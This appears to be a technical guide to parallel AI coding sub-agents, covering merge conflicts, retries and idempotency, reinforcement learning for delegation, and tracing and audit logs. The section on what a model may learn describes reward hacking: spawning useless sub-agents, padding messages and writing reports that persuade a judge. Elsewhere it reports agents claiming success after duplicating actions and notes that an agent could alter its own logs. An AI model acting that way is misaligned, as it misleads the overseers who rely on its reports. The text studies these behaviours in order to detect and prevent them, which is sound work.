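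Separate copies postpone conflicts until the merge. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) replayed 5,936 merges of overlapping changes by coding agents, and 21.1 percent produced a conflict that Git could detect. Git detects only textual conflicts, and *Claim Plane* (2026) notes that separate copies don't show that two changes are compatible. If one sub-agent renames `requireLogin` while another adds a call to the old name in a different file, the merge succeeds but the application breaks. The owner therefore has to run the tests again after merging.

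Claude Code can give a sub-agent a temporary worktree and then block its edits to the main copy. However, if the user permanently approves a shell command in one worktree, the approval usually applies in all of them, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Misplaced and missing results

Parallel calls rarely finish in the order they started. If a script adds each answer to a list as it arrives, the fifth answer may belong to file 12. Python's `gather` and Claude Code's `pipeline()` both keep the original order, but a script can still change which position belongs to which file. When Anthropic's sample script removes the empty result for file 9, the answer for file 10 moves into ninth place. Storing each answer under its file's path prevents this.

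Some calls will also fail while the rest succeed. By default, `gather` raises an error when one read fails, and the script gets none of the other texts. With `return_exceptions=True`, `gather` returns the error in the failed file's place. The script should then compare the files it expected with the answers it received, as the longer workflow script does. Comparing only the totals is weaker, because a duplicate answer for one file can hide a missing answer for another.

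Rate limits are a common cause of partial failure. A model provider accepts only so many requests per minute, and 40 sub-agents that start together can exceed the limit. The harness can safely repeat a rejected request after waiting for the time the provider specifies. If a user reaches a limit on total usage, a workflow in an interactive Claude Code session on a subscription can pause until the limit resets, but in a non-interactive run the affected sub-agents fail. The same script may therefore return all 40 answers in an interactive session but only 30 in a non-interactive run.

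### Retries that repeat an action

A timeout is more dangerous than a rejection because the request may have already taken effect. Reading a route file twice does no harm, but retrying a sub-agent's request to open a ticket for a missing login check may create a duplicate.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, created faults such as lost replies and delayed requests in six simulated services, including billing and email, and compared 25,930 runs with a record of every action the services had carried out. When a service had acted but its reply was lost, the strongest models almost always checked before retrying, and they repeated the action in 0.5 percent of runs. When the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and the same models repeated the action in 56 percent of runs. Automatic retries by the client software reduced the share of runs in which every action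 happened exactly once from 72 to 50 percent.

The remedy is to make the call idempotent, meaning safe to repeat. The client sends a label, called an idempotency key, with each request, and the service carries out only one request per key. When Li added key support to every action that needed it, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. With a small program that attached keys automatically, 99 percent of runs were correct.

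A retry has to reuse the original key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key from the agent's identity, the action, its content and a time window. A retry would therefore get a new key if it came from a replacement sub-agent with a new identity or fell in the next time window. For the tickets, a key made from the audit's name, the file and the route would be safer.

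This matters in Claude Code because a sub-agent that stalls restarts without its earlier conversation, so it may not know that it already opened a ticket. Any files it changed stay changed. The owner can avoid the problem by having sub-agents only report what they find, and opening the tickets after the merge. The agents' reports are little help in finding duplicates, because in 90 percent of the runs where Li found one, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

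### What the remedies add to the record

Most of these remedies also help someone reconstruct the run later.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it adds to the record |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Separate working copies | Agents overwriting each other's edits | A commit for each agent's changes, if the harness keeps it |
| Results stored by file path | Answers matched to the wrong file | A link between each answer and its file |
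| Idempotency keys | Repeated actions | The same label on every attempt at one action, if the log includes it |
| Lists of expected and received results | Unnoticed gaps | The names of the files without an answer |
| Limits on simultaneous calls | Overload and rejected requests | Nothing |

If the client software automatically retries a request without logging the retry, the trace shows one call even though the service received two.

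A trace needs explicit links between calls because start and end times alone can't reliably show which call led to which. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) describes an application that runs several tasks in parallel, each with a model call followed by a tool call. When two model calls end at nearly the same moment, a program that matches calls only by timing can link a tool call to the wrong model call. With ten route checks running at once, such a program could attribute the shortened read of file 17 to the sub-agent for file 18.

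## Training a model to delegate

Prompts and limits control what an orchestrator may delegate, but they don't make it good at delegating. According to *From Delegation to Coordination*, the open model Ling-3-Flash answered 59.0 percent of BrowseComp questions correctly when it worked alone and 58.0 percent when it could start sub-agents. After training on delegated runs, it scored 66.5 percent alone and 73.5 percent with sub-agents. Some larger models did better with sub-agents even without this training. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, went from 67.4 percent alone to 75.3 percent with sub-agents.

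A model that hasn't been trained to delegate may do all the work itself, start sub-agents for work that doesn't need them, or fail to give them information they need. One remedy is training it on examples of good delegation. *DynaFlow* (2026) did this with an orchestrator and found that lost information and the orchestrator's wrong judgments could still lead to wrong answers. The other main remedy is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely.

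### Which agent deserves the credit

Suppose the orchestrator divides the 40 route files among four sub-agents, and one of them wrongly reports file 17 as safe. If the final report repeats the mistake, it scores zero, and training that applies this score to every agent discourages the three sub-agents that were right as much as the one that was wrong. If the orchestrator instead notices the problem and rereads file 17 itself, the report scores one, and the same training rewards the sub-agent for its wrong answer.

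The credit assignment problem is the difficulty of working out how much each decision contributed to the final result. In a run with over a thousand steps, one final score gives little information about any single decision, according to Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*. The decision to start a sub-agent is especially hard to score, because a successful run doesn't show whether the orchestrator would have succeeded without the sub-agent. Zhang also found no method for training a model to decide when to stop.

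### Recursive Agent Optimization

*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent its own score. The same model acts as the orchestrator and every sub-agent, so training has to teach it both to delegate and to do the delegated work.

Each agent writes code in a Python session, much like a recursive language model. To delegate, it calls a function named `launch_subagent`:

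```python
reports = await asyncio.gather(*(
    launch_subagent(f"List every route in {folder} without a login check.")
    for folder in folders
))
```

The function is asynchronous, so the parent can start several sub-agents and wait for them together, or start one at a time when each needs the previous result. Sub-agents can start others up to a fixed depth. One attempt at a task therefore produces a tree of runs, with the orchestrator at the root. Every run in the tree gets this reward:

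R = own success + λ × (share of its direct sub-agents that succeeded)

Success is a number from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the delegation bonus. An agent without sub-agents gets no bonus. In the route example, the orchestrator rereads file 17 and delivers a correct report, so its own success is 1. Three of its four sub-agents succeeded, so with λ = 0.4 its reward is 1 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 1.3.

Training compares the reward of 1.3 with the rewards from the model's other attempts at the same task. The baseline for each attempt is the average reward of the orchestrators in the other attempts. If three other attempts earned 1.4, 0.4 and 0, the baseline for this one is 0.6. Subtracting the baseline from the attempt's reward gives its advantage, here 0.7, which determines whether training makes the attempt's choices more or less likely.

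| Run | Reward | Advantage |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Orchestrator | 1.3 | +0.7 |
| Each of the three correct sub-agents | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| Sub-agent that misjudged file 17 | 0 | −0.6 |

The sub-agents share the orchestrators' baseline because each attempt divides the task differently, which leaves no matching sub-tasks to compare. As a result, even a correct sub-agent can have a negative advantage. If the other orchestrators all earned 1.4, for example, its advantage would be −0.4. Gandhi and colleagues prove that the baseline doesn't bias training on average, but they acknowledge that another baseline might produce less noise.

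The last step gives each depth the same total weight, because otherwise a depth with many runs would dominate training. With one orchestrator and 40 sub-agents, the orchestrator's run counts 20.5 times and each sub-agent's run about 0.51 times.

Separate scores and depth weighting both helped in a test on crafting tasks. With both, the trained model solved 89 percent of the tasks. It solved 75 percent without the weighting, 79 percent when sub-agents received the orchestrator's reward instead of separate scores, and 61 percent with neither.

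### Why the bonus uses a rate

A bonus for the number of successful sub-agents would reward the orchestrator for starting more of them. In the example, this bonus would raise the reward to 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2, and ten more trivial sub-tasks would raise it to 6.2. With a bonus based on the success rate, the same ten sub-tasks raise the reward only from 1.3 to 1.37, and it can never exceed 1.4.

Gandhi and colleagues trained models with both versions of the bonus. With the count, the model started more and more sub-agents on easy, unnecessary tasks, each training step took longer, and the success rate fell sharply after step 40. Training with the rate stayed stable. This shows that the rate is safer than the count, but the experiment didn't include a version without a bonus. They used the bonus for only one of the three main benchmarks and set λ to zero for the other two.

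### Results on three benchmarks

Gandhi and colleagues compared models trained to use sub-agents with the same models trained to work alone. In TextCraft-Synth, an agent crafts items from ingredients, often making many intermediate items first. In Oolong-Real, it answers questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, and in DeepDive, it must carry out chains of web searches. The times in the table cover only tasks on which both agents succeeded or, for Oolong-Real, scored above zero.

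| Benchmark and model | Context window in training / at test | Score, single agent | Score, with sub-agents | Time, single agent | Time, with sub-agents |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| TextCraft-Synth, Qwen3 4B | 8K / 8K | 24% | 95% | 7.1 s | 9.9 s |
| TextCraft-Synth, Qwen3 4B | 40K / 256K | 73% | 96% | 35.7 s | 19.8 s |
| Oolong-Real, Qwen3-VL 30B | 32K / 256K | 0.203 | 0.320 | 12.6 s | 175.4 s |
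| DeepDive, Qwen3 4B | 40K / 256K | 24% | 40% | 13.3 s | 233.0 s |

The often-quoted speed gain of up to 2.5 times comes from the hard crafting tasks with the larger window, where the average time fell from 180.0 to 73.3 seconds. The single agent solved only 20 percent of those tasks, so the comparison covers a small part of them. Crafting suits parallel work, and 83.9 percent of its sub-agents ran concurrently. In DeepDive, where each search depends on the last, only 1.6 percent ran concurrently, and the system with sub-agents took about 18 times as long as the single agent.

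The crafting result is the strongest. Both agents trained only on medium tasks, but the one with sub-agents solved 88 percent of the hard tasks, even with an 8,000-token window. The single agent with the larger window still solved only 48 percent when it had 25 tries at each hard task and needed just one success.

The Oolong-Real comparison is less even. The single agent trained with a context window too small for the transcripts, so it learned to search them for text patterns. It still did this at test time, when its window was large enough to read them. Its instructions discouraged pattern matching, while the other agent's forbade it. Some of the gap between the agents may therefore come from the small training window and the different prompts.

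DeepDive had only 50 test questions, so the scores correspond to 12 and 20 correct answers. On questions that both agents solved, the system with sub-agents used 28 times as many tokens. Gandhi and colleagues didn't report a test with repeated attempts on DeepDive, so the extra tokens could explain the gain.

None of these benchmarks involves programming, and the sub-tasks mostly resemble smaller versions of the main task. In a fourth experiment, agents had to find a single relevant email. Training with sub-agents was faster at first, but the single agent caught up. Checking one short route file is probably closer to the email search than to a hard crafting task.

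### Training only the orchestrator

Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, learned to delegate in a different way. As the Kimi Team describes in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), reinforcement learning changed only the orchestrator. The sub-agents were fixed earlier versions of the model, and training treated their reports like any other tool result. This avoids having to divide credit among sub-agents, since none of them learns anything. The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

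R = λ₁ × parallel reward + λ₂ × finish rate + task result

The orchestrator receives the parallel reward for starting sub-agents. Without it, training can settle into what the team calls serial collapse, where the orchestrator does everything itself. But this reward also encourages the orchestrator to start sub-agents without dividing the task usefully. The finish rate counters that by rewarding completed sub-tasks. Both λ values shrink to zero during training, so only the task result counts by the end.

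The team also limited critical steps, which count only the longest branch of each parallel group. A useless sub-agent therefore adds no critical steps if it finishes before the longest branch.

The training tasks, such as searching many independent sources, were too large for one agent to finish within its step limit. The prompts never told the orchestrator to work in parallel. During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together.

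| Benchmark | K2.5 as a single agent | K2.5 with sub-agents |
| :- | :- | :- |
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's internal benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, a test of broad information gathering, the system with sub-agents reached a given score in at most a third of the time, and at best in less than a quarter. Its 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp falls to 3.5 points against a single agent that discarded its history whenever its context window filled up, which scored 74.9. The table compares the same trained model in two setups, so it doesn't show how much the delegation training contributed. Gao and colleagues found that, even with this training, K2.5 was not the orchestrator that saved the most time.

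Later work keeps the sub-agents fixed but changes the reward. *E³-Orch* (2026) scores the orchestrator on the task result, the cost, and whether its plans are complete and executable. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) uses feedback from the sub-agents to train the orchestrator.

### Training the sub-agents too

*From Delegation to Coordination* tested a version of each approach on a Ling-3-Flash model already trained on example runs. Its own method, LEAD-RL, trains the orchestrator and the sub-agents together, and a second model rates every sub-agent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful.

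The judgment limits how the team's result affects each sub-agent. A sub-agent whose report was helpful can earn credit if the team succeeds but is not penalized if the team fails. If its report was harmful, it can be penalized when the team fails but earns no credit when the team succeeds. A sub-agent with a neutral report shares the team's credit or penalty. So if the final route report is wrong, the three correct sub-agents are not penalized, and if the orchestrator corrects the mistake about file 17, the sub-agent that made it earns no credit.

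| Training | BrowseComp score | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Example runs only | 72.50% | 12.89% | 403 |
| Then orchestrator only | 70.39% | 11.21% | 422 |
| Then all agents, same credit for each | 71.00% | 13.84% | 323 |
| Then all agents, LEAD-RL | 73.49% | 9.87% | 244 |

Two of the three kinds of reinforcement learning made the model less accurate. The example runs had already raised accuracy from 58.0 to 72.5 percent, and LEAD-RL added only one point. Its clearer benefit was a 39.5 percent shorter critical path, even though the reward didn't include speed. The paper suggests that better reports reduced the need for follow-up searches, but it didn't test this.

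The orchestrator-only result shows that the approach can fail, but it doesn't refute the Kimi K2.5 results, because Kimi K2.5 used a different model, different training tasks and a reward for delegation.

### Judging a sub-task without an exact check

In the crafting tasks, a program can check whether a sub-agent made the right items. Most sub-tasks that a model invents have no such check, so Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as a judge on the other two benchmarks. On Oolong-Real, the judge had to compare the answer with the text and fail any sub-agent that relied on pattern matching. On DeepDive, it also had to fail sub-agents that passed on nearly their whole task without dividing it, even if the answer was correct.

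A judge that received the same shortened text of file 17 as the sub-agent would probably accept the wrong answer, as Jeffries's verifiers did, and training would reinforce the mistake. LEAD-RL's judge has an advantage because it also receives the correct final answer. It treats an unsupported guess as neutral even when the guess is right. But it receives at most 8,000 characters of the sub-agent's tool results, about the length of one route file, so it couldn't thoroughly check a report on ten files.

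In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li et al., 2026), the parent writes weighted success criteria before the sub-agent starts. The same model later scores the sub-agent's work against them, which gives partial credit instead of a pass or fail. Since one model writes the criteria, does the work and scores it, it could learn to inflate its scores. To prevent this, the researchers run the same sub-task several times, check the results with a program or an outside judge, and train the model to write criteria that rank successful attempts above failed ones.

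The training also rewards useful divisions of the task. When the whole task succeeds, each delegation receives a reward equal to the fraction of the tree's final branches that lie under it. A delegation that covers ten of 40 final branches receives 0.25, and one that covers a single branch receives 0.025. The complete method beat earlier recursive agents by an average of 5.38 points on TextCraft-Synth and 13.14 on a second benchmark, TextWorld-Sync.

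### What a model may learn instead

Each of these rewards measures good delegation only indirectly, so a model can raise its reward without delegating better. Researchers have observed some of these shortcuts, while others follow from how the rewards work.

| Behaviour | What encourages it | Evidence |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Starting many easy, unnecessary sub-agents | A bonus for each success | Observed by Gandhi and colleagues |
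| Writing more misleading reports | The same credit for every agent | Observed in the LEAD-RL comparison, as a rise of about one point |
| Padding messages | A judge that scores messages | Reported by Zhang for agents that debate each other |
| Starting sub-agents without dividing the work | A reward for parallel sub-agents | Described by the Kimi Team, without figures |
| Giving one sub-agent a trivial task | A bonus for the success rate | Inference: one easy success earns the full bonus |
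| Splitting a sub-task into needless branches | A reward for the share of branches | Inference: 30 branches instead of ten would raise a share of 10/40 to 30/60 |
| Writing reports that persuade the judge | A judge that sees only part of the evidence | Inference |

Persuasive reports matter most for an audit because they would mislead the orchestrator and human readers as well as the judge. LEAD-RL's drop in harmful reports doesn't rule them out, since the same judge seems to have assigned credit during training and produced the final labels. The rise in correct answers suggests that the reports did improve, but the rise is small.

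The owner of the route files could test for this by removing login checks on purpose. Because the owner knows where they were, a program can score each sub-agent's report exactly. If the judge's scores rise during training while the exact scores stay flat, the model is learning to raise the judge's scores without finding more missing checks.

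## Recording what each agent and tool did

To find the mistake about file 17 after the run, the owner needs the text that the file-reading tool returned to the sub-agent. Neither the final report nor the sub-agent's verdict contains it. The trace may not contain it either, because OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many monitoring tools accept, leaves out tool results unless the builder chooses to record them.

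### What to record for each step

Every model call and every tool call should leave an entry. The middle column of the table follows the sub-agent that read file 17.

| Field | Entry for file 17 | What a reader can't tell without it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Full input to the model | Instructions, task and the text of lines 1 to 100 | Whether the model ever had the missing lines |
| Model output | The request to read the file, then the verdict | What the sub-agent concluded before the merge |
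| Tool name and arguments | `read_file` and the file's path | Which file the tool opened |
| Raw result | Lines 1 to 100 | That the text was incomplete |
| Status | No error | Whether the call failed or timed out |
| Start and end time | 12 milliseconds apart | Whether an edit came before or after the read |
| Model version | The model that answered | Whether a later test uses the same model |
| Permissions | Reading and searching only | Whether the sub-agent could have changed the file |
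| Identifier of the causing step | The run of the sub-agent for file 17 | Which of the 40 tasks the read belongs to |

A tool result can exist in two versions, like the full output and the preview in Bui's OpenDev. If the trace stores only the full output, a reader will think the model received all of it, and if it stores only the preview, the rest may be lost. The builder should record both the tool's output and the text that entered the context window.

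For file 17, the two versions are identical because the tool itself cut the text. Comparing the result with the file reveals the cut, but a programmer may have edited the file since the audit. The record should therefore also identify the code version, for instance by its Git commit.

The model that runs a sub-agent can also differ from the one requested. According to Anthropic, Claude Code uses a substitute if an organisation's settings block the model named in a workflow script. A record that copied the model's name from the script would then be wrong.

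### Spans and parent links

Tracing tools usually store these entries as spans. Each span has its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. All the spans in a run share a trace identifier. Without its other fields, the span for the read of file 17 might look like this:

```json
{
  "trace_id": "4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736",
  "span_id": "b7ad6b7169203331",
  "parent_id": "00f067aa0ba902b7",
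  "name": "execute_tool read_file",
  "start": "10:04:12.310",
  "end": "10:04:12.322"
}
```

The parent here is the run of the sub-agent for file 17, which has its own parent. A reader can follow the parent identifiers up to the orchestrator even if ten sub-agents read files in the same second.

A parent link records what started a step, but not what information the step used. The final report draws on 40 answers, but its span has only one parent. OpenTelemetry allows extra links between spans for such cases. The next section explains how to record where a claim came from.

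### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

OpenTelemetry publishes conventions that standardize the names of spans and their fields, so that one company's tool can read another's traces. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models and tools, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents.

| Span | What it covers | Content recorded only by choice |
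| :- | :- | :- |
| `chat` | A request to a model | Instructions, input and output |
| `invoke_agent` | A run of an agent | Instructions, input, output and tool definitions |
| `invoke_workflow` | A process that coordinates several agents | Input and output |
| `execute_tool` | A tool call | Arguments and result |

The workflow span is a recent addition from version 1.41, which also split the agent span into separate forms for same-process and remote agents, according to the database company Greptime (2026). OpenTelemetry advises that software report a workflow only if it can reliably tell one from an agent. Some frameworks treat a workflow as an agent, so the same audit can produce different trees in different frameworks.

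By default, a tool span records the tool's name, the call's identifier and, if the call fails, the error type. The arguments and result are optional because they can contain sensitive information. A default trace of the route audit would therefore contain 40 spans named `execute_tool read_file`, but no file paths or code. According to *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026), the setting `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_CONTENT` controls message content and tool arguments. Its default value is `NO_CONTENT`.

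A trace can be missing text even when content recording is turned on, because the conventions let tracing software shorten messages that the model received in full. The published fields for these spans also don't cover permissions or whether a result is complete, so the builder has to add fields for both.

Some of the standard fields need interpretation. Holloran points out that a model span should cover the whole operation, including automatic retries, so one span can represent several requests. Providers also count input tokens differently. If a sub-agent sends 5,000 tokens of cached instructions and 2,000 new tokens, Anthropic reports an input count of 2,000 and lists the cached tokens separately, whereas OpenAI reports 7,000. Under the convention, the trace should record the total. If the tracing software copies each provider's number unchanged, the Anthropic run looks far cheaper than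 it was.

The conventions are still unstable. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran found everything in the repository still marked "Development", which means that names can change. The name for the count of tokens written to a cache has apparently changed already, since it contained `cache_creation` in the earlier page on agent spans and contains `cache_write` in Holloran's account. Older tracing software should keep using the old names unless the user opts in to the new ones, so two tools in the same run may label the same thing differently. Anyone keeping traces long term should store the version of the conventions with each trace.

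Companies are adopting the conventions before there is a stable version. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic began a public beta in October that exports OpenTelemetry traces from its API, managed agents and development kits. According to the monitoring company Honeycomb, Claude Code can also send OpenTelemetry data and sets many of the agent fields itself. For other frameworks, someone has to find where in the code each span should begin and end. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes testing a team of agents on this work, with a program that checks the resulting data and engineers who review the code.

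### The span tree for the route audit

A harness that follows the conventions could record the audit as the tree below. Each line is a span, indented under its parent. The notes on the right explain the spans and are not part of their names.

```text
invoke_agent orchestrator
├─ chat                               writes the workflow script
├─ execute_tool Workflow
│  └─ invoke_workflow check-routes
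│     ├─ invoke_agent file 1
│     ├─ ...
│     ├─ invoke_agent file 17
│     │  ├─ chat                      requests the file
│     │  ├─ execute_tool read_file    no error; lines 1-100 of 200
│     │  └─ chat                      reports no missing login check
│     ├─ ...
│     └─ invoke_agent file 40
└─ chat                               writes the final report
```

If every sub-agent makes two model calls and one tool call, the tree has 165 spans, and none of them contains an error. A span's status records whether the operation failed, and the shortened read of file 17 did not fail. Honeycomb advises builders to copy the error status of a failed tool call to its parent span. This would make a crashed read visible higher in the tree, but it would not expose the problem with file 17, because that read has no error status to copy.

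The line-count comparison from the earlier scripts would detect the problem if the harness adds both counts, here 100 and 200, to the span. A search for spans where the counts differ then finds file 17 without anyone opening 40 results. Line counts also reveal almost nothing private, so the owner can keep them even when the trace excludes the code.

### Passing the identifier to another process

Within a single process, the tracing library keeps track of the current span and makes it the parent of the next one. A sub-agent in another process starts without that information. Unless the harness passes it on, the sub-agent's first span has no parent and starts a new trace that isn't linked to the orchestrator's.

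For web requests, the usual solution is a header called `traceparent`:

```text
00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-53995c3f42cd8ad8-01
```

The parts are the version of the format, the trace identifier, the identifier of the calling span, and a flag showing whether the caller is recording this trace. A sub-agent that runs as a local command receives no web request, so the harness can put the same text in an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. OpenTelemetry was still asking for help in 2026 to stabilise this method. The steps are:

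1. The harness opens a span for the delegation.
2. It starts the sub-agent's process with that span's identifier in the environment.
3. The sub-agent's tracing library reads the identifier and uses it as the parent of the first span.
4. If the sub-agent starts another process, its harness passes on the identifier of its own current span.

The harness should set the identifier separately for each process. If 40 sub-agents read one shared variable that the harness keeps overwriting, some will attach their spans to the wrong task. The harness also shouldn't pass the identifier in the prompt, because the model would have to copy it correctly.

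### Tool calls inside a script

JSON tool calls leave a record almost as a side effect. The loop in Valente's agent Ark stores every tool request with its arguments and output because it uses them to build the model's next input. Ark discards this memory when the run ends, but the harness handles every value before then and could log it.

A code action can bypass this mechanism. When the model submits the script that reads 40 route files, an ordinary harness runs it as one command and may record only the script and its printed output, not the 40 `read_file` calls the script made.

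*Recursive Agent Harnesses* has the same problem on a larger scale, because its scripts start complete sub-agents. Lumer and colleagues describe the sub-agents' reasoning, tool calls and file changes as "invisible to the parent". For an auditor to see this work, the sub-agents' processes have to write their own spans and receive the parent's identifier.

The table compares the records. The last column assumes that every tool function logs its own calls.

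| Question | JSON calls | Saved script alone | Script with logged calls |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| What could the agent have done next? | Not recorded | Every branch is in the code | Every branch is in the code |
| Which branch ran? | The calls show the path taken | Not recorded | Clear if the branches make different calls |
| What arguments did a tool receive? | Recorded | Only fixed values are visible | Recorded |
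| What did the tool return? | Recorded | Not recorded | Recorded |
| Where did an argument come from? | The reader has to compare values | The variables show it | The variables show it |
| What values did the agent calculate between calls? | Recorded if the model writes them out | Only the formula is visible | Recorded if the script prints them or passes them to a tool |

Suppose the script for the route files reads a file in sections whenever the line count shows that the first read was incomplete. The saved script proves that this safeguard existed, but not that it ran for file 17. If the calls were logged, an auditor can see whether a second read followed the first.

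The builder can add the logging where the script can't forget it, inside the tool function:

```python
async def read_file(path):
    with tracer.start_as_current_span("execute_tool read_file") as span:
        span.set_attribute("gen_ai.operation.name", "execute_tool")
        span.set_attribute("gen_ai.tool.name", "read_file")
        span.set_attribute("gen_ai.tool.call.arguments", json.dumps({"path": path}))
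        text = await read_from_disk(path)
        span.set_attribute("gen_ai.tool.call.result", text)
        return text
```

The model's script still calls `read_file(path)` as before, but every call now creates a span with its argument and result. However, a script running in the same process as the tools might open the file with Python's own functions and leave no span. To prevent this, the builder has to block direct access to the files and run the tools outside the script's sandbox.

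With Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, the developer's application can log every tool call, including those made by a script. For a script's call, the `caller` field contains the identifier of the script run, which the application can use as the parent link. If the model made the call directly, the field's value is `direct`. Calculations inside the script leave no log entry of their own.

### The files that Claude Code keeps

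Claude Code saves the script of every workflow run to a file in the session's directory. An owner who keeps only this file will have the audit's plan but not the 40 answers.

The progress view adds each sub-agent's prompt and answer in full, but not its complete tool results. The owner has to open the stored transcript to check what the sub-agent for file 17 received from its tools.

A workflow script can't read the current time or generate random numbers, because a relaunched run has to repeat the same calls. This restriction could also help an auditor, who could rerun the script with its input and the saved results of all the sub-agents to work out every variable and branch without calling a model. The rerun would not show how a sub-agent reached its answer, which is recorded in that sub-agent's transcript.

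A stalled sub-agent may have changed files before it was restarted. An auditor who reads only the successful attempt may therefore see an edit without finding the tool call that made it.

### Storage and private data

Full inputs take little space to store for a job of this size. The 40 sub-agents' 480,000 input tokens are roughly two megabytes of text. For a single agent that reads one file per pass, storing each message once and recording which messages went into each request would reduce the stored input from 1,845,000 tokens to about 85,000, plus whatever the agent writes.

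Many tracing services cap the size of a field, which is often a bigger obstacle. For production, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and keeping only a reference in the span. The owner can then let engineers see timings and errors while giving fewer people access to prompts and results. OpenTelemetry's conventions don't yet define a common form for these references, so the builder has to choose one and make sure the references still work when somebody needs them.

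Sampling can also remove evidence. To save money, tracing systems often keep only some traces, and they may choose which ones at the start of a run, before anyone knows that it contains a mistake. An owner who relies on traces for audits should keep all of them. OpenTelemetry's design for uploading content helps because it calls the upload function whether or not the system keeps the span.

Route files may contain passwords or access keys, and other tools return customer records. The upload function can remove this data before storage, but redaction can destroy evidence that an auditor needs. The function should therefore replace the sensitive data with a marker and leave the rest of the text and the line numbers unchanged. If the owner has to keep the original, it should go in the restricted store with a deletion date.

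### Protecting the record from changes

A transcript on the user's machine is an ordinary file, so anyone with write access can change "line 100" to "line 200" and make the sub-agent's verdict look better supported than it was. An agent that runs shell commands under the same account may have that access.

Append-only storage is the simplest protection. The harness sends each entry to a separate service that accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions until a set date. The account that runs the agents must not be able to change that rule.

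A hash chain makes changes detectable. A hash is a short value that a program computes from some data, and even a small change to the data produces a different value. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n)

Suppose the read of file 17 is entry 70 of 165. If someone changes that entry, h₇₀ no longer matches, and neither does any later hash. But anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute the 96 hashes from h₇₀ to h₁₆₅ in a moment. The chain only helps if the harness has already sent the latest hash somewhere that person can't reach. That copy also reveals whether someone cut entries off the end.

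The logging service can digitally sign the entries or the latest hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signature is useless if the secret key is in the sandbox where the agent runs its code.

These methods protect an entry only after the harness has written it. They can't restore a tool call that nobody logged. They also wouldn't correct the wrong verdict based on the shortened read, but would preserve an accurate record of both. An owner who suspects missing entries has to compare the trace with an independent record, such as the model provider's list of requests.

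### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit decisions, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it operates. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

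The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A provider should check which date now applies to its system.

Article 12 lists specific log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the people who verified a match. For other systems, the provider has to decide which events matter. The article doesn't prescribe a trace format, hash chains or signatures. OpenTelemetry's default fields would be a doubtful choice for a system built like the route audit, because a record of 40 successful reads that omits their paths and contents would do little to help anyone identify a risk. The route audit itself normally wouldn't be classified as high-risk,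 since that depends mainly on a system's purpose, not on whether it uses sub-agents.

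## Linking a final claim to the tool output behind it

A complete, unaltered trace of the route audit would contain the request for file 17, the 100 lines the tool returned and the verdict that followed, and its parent links would show which agent made each call. But no entry would record whether those 100 lines justify the verdict. The trace gives the order of events, and the tool's output could come before the verdict, or even cause it, without being a good reason for it.

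### What happened and what supports a claim

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on agent records, distinguishes two descriptions of a run. Execution provenance is a graph of the whole run, with nodes for steps, such as a tool call, and for pieces of content, such as a tool result or a verdict. Evidence tracing is a narrower view of that graph that shows what supports, contradicts or went into each claim. The survey defines nine relations between nodes. The examples below assume that the unprotected route in file 17 is on line 150.

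| Relation | Meaning | Example | How to establish it |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Use | A step received some content | The model call that wrote the verdict received lines 1 to 100 | Read the log |
| Generate | A step produced some content | `read_file` returned those lines | Read the log |
| Update | New content replaced old content in the same place | A second check overwrites the verdict stored for file 17 | Read the log, if the store keeps versions |
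| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen | A notice about a partial read leads to a second read | Read the log if the harness started the step, otherwise rerun without the cause |
| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without something | A sub-agent searches for `checkSession` because a shared file names it | Rerun without it |
| Derive | One piece of content is a reworked version of another | The report restates the sub-agent's verdict | Compare the texts |
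| Support | Some content is a good reason to accept a claim | A call to `requireLogin` supports the claim that its route has a login check | Judge both texts |
| Contradict | Two pieces of content can't both be true | Line 150 contradicts "file 17 is safe" | Judge both texts |
| Invalidate | Newer evidence makes an earlier claim unusable | A later read of all 200 lines overturns the verdict | Judge both texts, their dates and their authority |

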